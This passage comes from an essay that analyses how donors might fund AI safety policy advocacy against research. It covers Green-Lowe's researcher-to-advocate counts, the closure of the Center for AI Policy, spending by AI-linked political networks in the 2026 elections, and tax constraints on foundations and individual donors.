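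Only the second came with a number. Open Philanthropy said that when a group limits how much it takes from one source, a dollar from someone else can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and the group does v units. The outside dollar does v units, and the dollar it unlocks does v units instead of the 1 it would have done elsewhere, so the outside donor's gift is worth 2v − 1 units. The match adds value only if the group does more good per dollar than the marginal grant. The gift is worth two units if the group is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and five units if it is three times as good.

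Such differences probably exist, given the grants that Good Ventures declined. But the estimate describes the opportunities that Open Philanthropy could offer the donors it was recruiting, not those that a billion dollars of new money would fund. It also covers AI safety and security as a whole, so the multiple for policy alone could be higher or lower. Good Ventures now spends much faster than it did then, which should make its marginal grant weaker and outside donors' grants look better by comparison. But new donors are also arriving, and they will fill the best gaps first, leaving weaker opportunities for those who follow.

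### When one party adopts the idea

An association with one political party can harm a group more than an association with one donor. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI that required developers to report the results of some safety tests, and President Trump revoked it. Readers of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a 2025 essay by Jason Green-Lowe, disagreed about how much harm the episode did. Green-Lowe was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a 501(c)(4) group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules.

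One reader argued that advocates had created lasting Republican opposition to a previously neutral issue just by taking technocratic ideas to the people in power. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was shallow. The Republican staff he met in 2025 did not object to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to hear the new administration's position. But he agreed that the executive order was a mistake. His rule was to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and an executive order cannot have sponsors. He also thought this order would have reduced the risk only slightly. His critic replied that a company that has to report bad test results has a strong incentive to improve them.

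Events since then mostly support Green-Lowe's view of Republican legislators. Jay Obernolte co-wrote the leading House bill on frontier AI, and Doug Fiefia won a primary after fighting for safety rules in Utah. But the White House stopped Fiefia's bill, so support from friendly Republican legislators was not enough to pass it.

A policy victory that only one party supports can make the next one harder to win, and a grant report written soon after the victory won't show this. A funder could ask a policy group which members of the other party would publicly support its proposal. If the group can't name any, the proposal's chances depend on who wins the next election.

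### Research against advocacy

People who agree that policy work deserves more money still disagree about what kind to fund. Green-Lowe argued in his 2025 essays that the field had plenty of proposals but almost nobody to draft them as legislation or persuade Congress to pass them. He listed eleven academic proposals, often several years old, that nobody had turned into detailed bills.

He supported the argument with two counts. For the first, he used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to sort people who worked on AI governance in the United States into researchers and advocates by job title, dividing managers and support staff between the two groups. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out government employees, technical researchers and his own staff of ten. Counting all ten as advocates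 would lower the ratio to 3.1. He kept the list private to protect organisations that prefer a low profile, so others can't easily check his judgements.

The second count covered the people who make AI safety grants at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Green-Lowe found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one, for a total equivalent to five advocates. Using a similar method, he counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers, nearly four for every advocate. He suspected that these grantmakers funded research because it was what they understood.

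The second ratio depends heavily on how the five borderline people are classified. Researchers outnumber advocates by 2.2 to one if all five count as advocates, and by 8.6 to one if all five count as researchers. The count doesn't show that their backgrounds caused their decisions. Tax law gives a foundation a separate reason to prefer research, whoever works there. Green-Lowe estimated that an ordinary charity could do only about 40 per cent of the kind of work CAIP did.

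#### How many researchers an advocate needs

Green-Lowe argued against the ratio on the grounds that policy research does good only through the people who use it. If only 60 advocates can use the results, he wrote, the 200th person to study AI risks adds little. He described the value of governance work as roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the people promoting them.

That has the same structure as the toy model of technical and policy work when institutions would do nothing by themselves, so the best split is again even. With 3.6 researchers for each advocate, the field would achieve 68 per cent of what it could with equal numbers. Old ideas also remain usable, which strengthens his case. If past research is worth half of what the field could produce in a year with everyone doing research, the best split for that year is one researcher for every three advocates.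 If AI changes so quickly that last year's proposals are out of date, the best split moves back towards equal numbers.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover", and that in 2023 companies had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society groups. It also repeats the figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate, which appears to come from Green-Lowe, so the two essays aren't independent evidence for it.

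#### What happened to CAIP

CAIP started in 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, though none of those bills became law. It also wrote a model bill under which outside auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems, and a new federal office could block a release if the audit was inadequate.

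The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP more than once, but most of the large funders declined. In 2025 Green-Lowe appealed to the public for money, saying that CAIP would otherwise have to close within about a month. It closed later that year. He blames the funders for reading too much into the departure of one early leader, who he says lost interest mostly for private reasons. He says donors told him that other groups were more cost-effective but "couldn't or wouldn't say" which effects they thought were cheaper elsewhere. A former employee also said that CAIP had hired too quickly, lacked some skills it needed and disagreed internally about its direction.

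One reader of his appeal urged donors to be careful, because if every well-informed funder has turned a group down, they may know something they can't publish, such as a complaint from a congressional office. Green-Lowe accepted that this would be a good reason to decline and said he would have trusted such a judgement if anyone had told him of one. A funder that keeps its reasons secret protects its sources but prevents the next advocacy group from learning what went wrong.

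#### The best case for caution

CAIP's failure is weak evidence about advocacy in general. A better objection to Green-Lowe's argument is that successful advocacy for a bad policy can do harm for decades, whereas a useless research paper only wastes its budget. In his formula, the quality of the ideas can be negative, in which case more powerful advocacy does more harm. The same uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm led Luke Muehlhauser to fund research first.

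Green-Lowe replied that the time for such doubt had passed. He thought it clearly better for a developer to get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model, whether from an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an employee with legal protection for speaking out. He pointed out that even Muehlhauser had tentatively endorsed some policies by 2023. His argument is convincing for whistleblower protection and modest audit rules, but less so for CAIP's own bill, which included emergency powers over AI, the kind of authority that Dean Ball expects governments to misuse.

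The Nunn-Lugar law supports part of each side's case, since Nunn relied on both Carter's study and Carter's briefings. Foundations had paid for Carter's work as an expert as well as the study. A funder who can't pay for lobbying could look for other researchers who know a subject deeply and are willing to spend a week in a senator's office.

Lists of policy grants may overstate the money available for full-time advocates. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* reported finding only three grants for policy work in a search of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants. A reader then named five more of over $1 million each, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The author conceded that the search had been crude but replied that all five recipients seemed to be ordinary charities, which face tight limits on political activity. The largest public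 exception the author had found was $3 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan 501(c)(4) group.

### What the 2026 elections bought

The largest sums spent on AI policy in 2026 probably went into elections, and most of that money came from people with a financial interest in AI. The two networks that spent the most were Public First, which supports stricter rules, and Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. The table combines campaign filings reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) with results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

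| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Anthropic, which gave about half | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
| Raised | $80 million | $125 million |
| Spent | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

Together they spent at least $117 million in one election, more than the roughly $102 million that Open Philanthropy gave CSET, the Georgetown think tank, for seven years of work. Elon Musk spent far more than they did on the same election, more than $445 million.

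The win rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. Both networks also did most of their work in primaries, where a party chooses its candidate and few voters know the names. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of campaign filings by the American news site The Intercept, which found that by late October the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) puts Leading the Future's share of the primary spending at $27.38 million. That leaves about $23.3 million for Public First, far below its own total of $63 million, which probably includes advertising and transfers that the analysis left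 out.

The most expensive fight was the June primary of Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Public First's $15 million would have paid for CSET for about a year. But the attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift, and another prominent donor, Ron Conway, later said he wouldn't give again.

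In November, public opinion seems to have mattered more than either network, so it is hard to credit either with many of the results. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won in Texas and Ohio partly by campaigning against data centres. Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. In South Carolina, two committees tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

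Winning candidates may not do what their backers want, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. The Democrats it has backed include a congressman who says AI could "destroy our kids".

Public First's best result may be the people it helped into office. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, will both sit in the new House, where they can draft bills and explain them to colleagues. This is close to what Green-Lowe wanted more of. But it doesn't guarantee a law, because a bill needs to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and be signed by the president. If it had an even chance at each stage, it would become law one time in eight, and opponents could stop it at any stage. Money that buys access to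 a few key legislators is therefore more useful for stopping a law than for passing one.

Public First also has the problem that Open Philanthropy described. It campaigns for rules on AI companies with money largely from one of them, Anthropic, which critics already accuse of lobbying for rules that benefit it. For that reason alone, a dollar from an independent donor might be worth more to the cause than a dollar from Anthropic.

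### The same plan for different donors

These limits can change whether a foundation should fund policy or technical work. In the two-state example, the next dollar did 1.8 times as much good in policy as in technical work, assuming an even chance that institutions are adequate and that other funders put 20 per cent of $1 billion into policy. If the policy work that a private foundation can legally fund does only half as much good per dollar as policy work in general, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the foundation should fund technical work instead. If the permitted work is nearly as good as other policy work, the foundation should still fund policy.

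An individual donor with the same beliefs could reach a different answer. She can pay for lobbying, but she can't deduct that money from her taxes. If the deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, her ratio is 1.8 × 0.65, or about 1.2, so policy is still slightly better. She and the foundation can also do more together than apart. In a $1 million project, the foundation can pay $850,000 for the research and training, and she can pay $150,000 for the lobbying.

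Small donors can be more useful than they expect, because a group that wants to show broad support may value a hundred modest gifts more than one large cheque. The researcher with three job offers has more reason to be careful. Federal campaign contributions above a low threshold are published under the donor's name, and a gift to one party's candidate could count against her if she later applies for a government post.

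Donors outside the United States cannot legally spend money on American elections unless they are US citizens or permanent residents. But a European donor may be well suited to fund a policy group in Brussels. An American foundation can fund the group too, although Open Philanthropy warned applicants that grants to foreign charities may need extra checks, and the group might lose some credibility by accepting American money.

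Employees of AI companies who plan to give away their shares can get the tax benefit at once by moving everything into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that they can draw on later. But they can then never use that money for elections, and can use very little of it for lobbying. Those who think a decisive vote on AI may come within a few years should keep part of the money out of foundations and funds like these. They should also expect legislators to ask whether they still own shares in the company.
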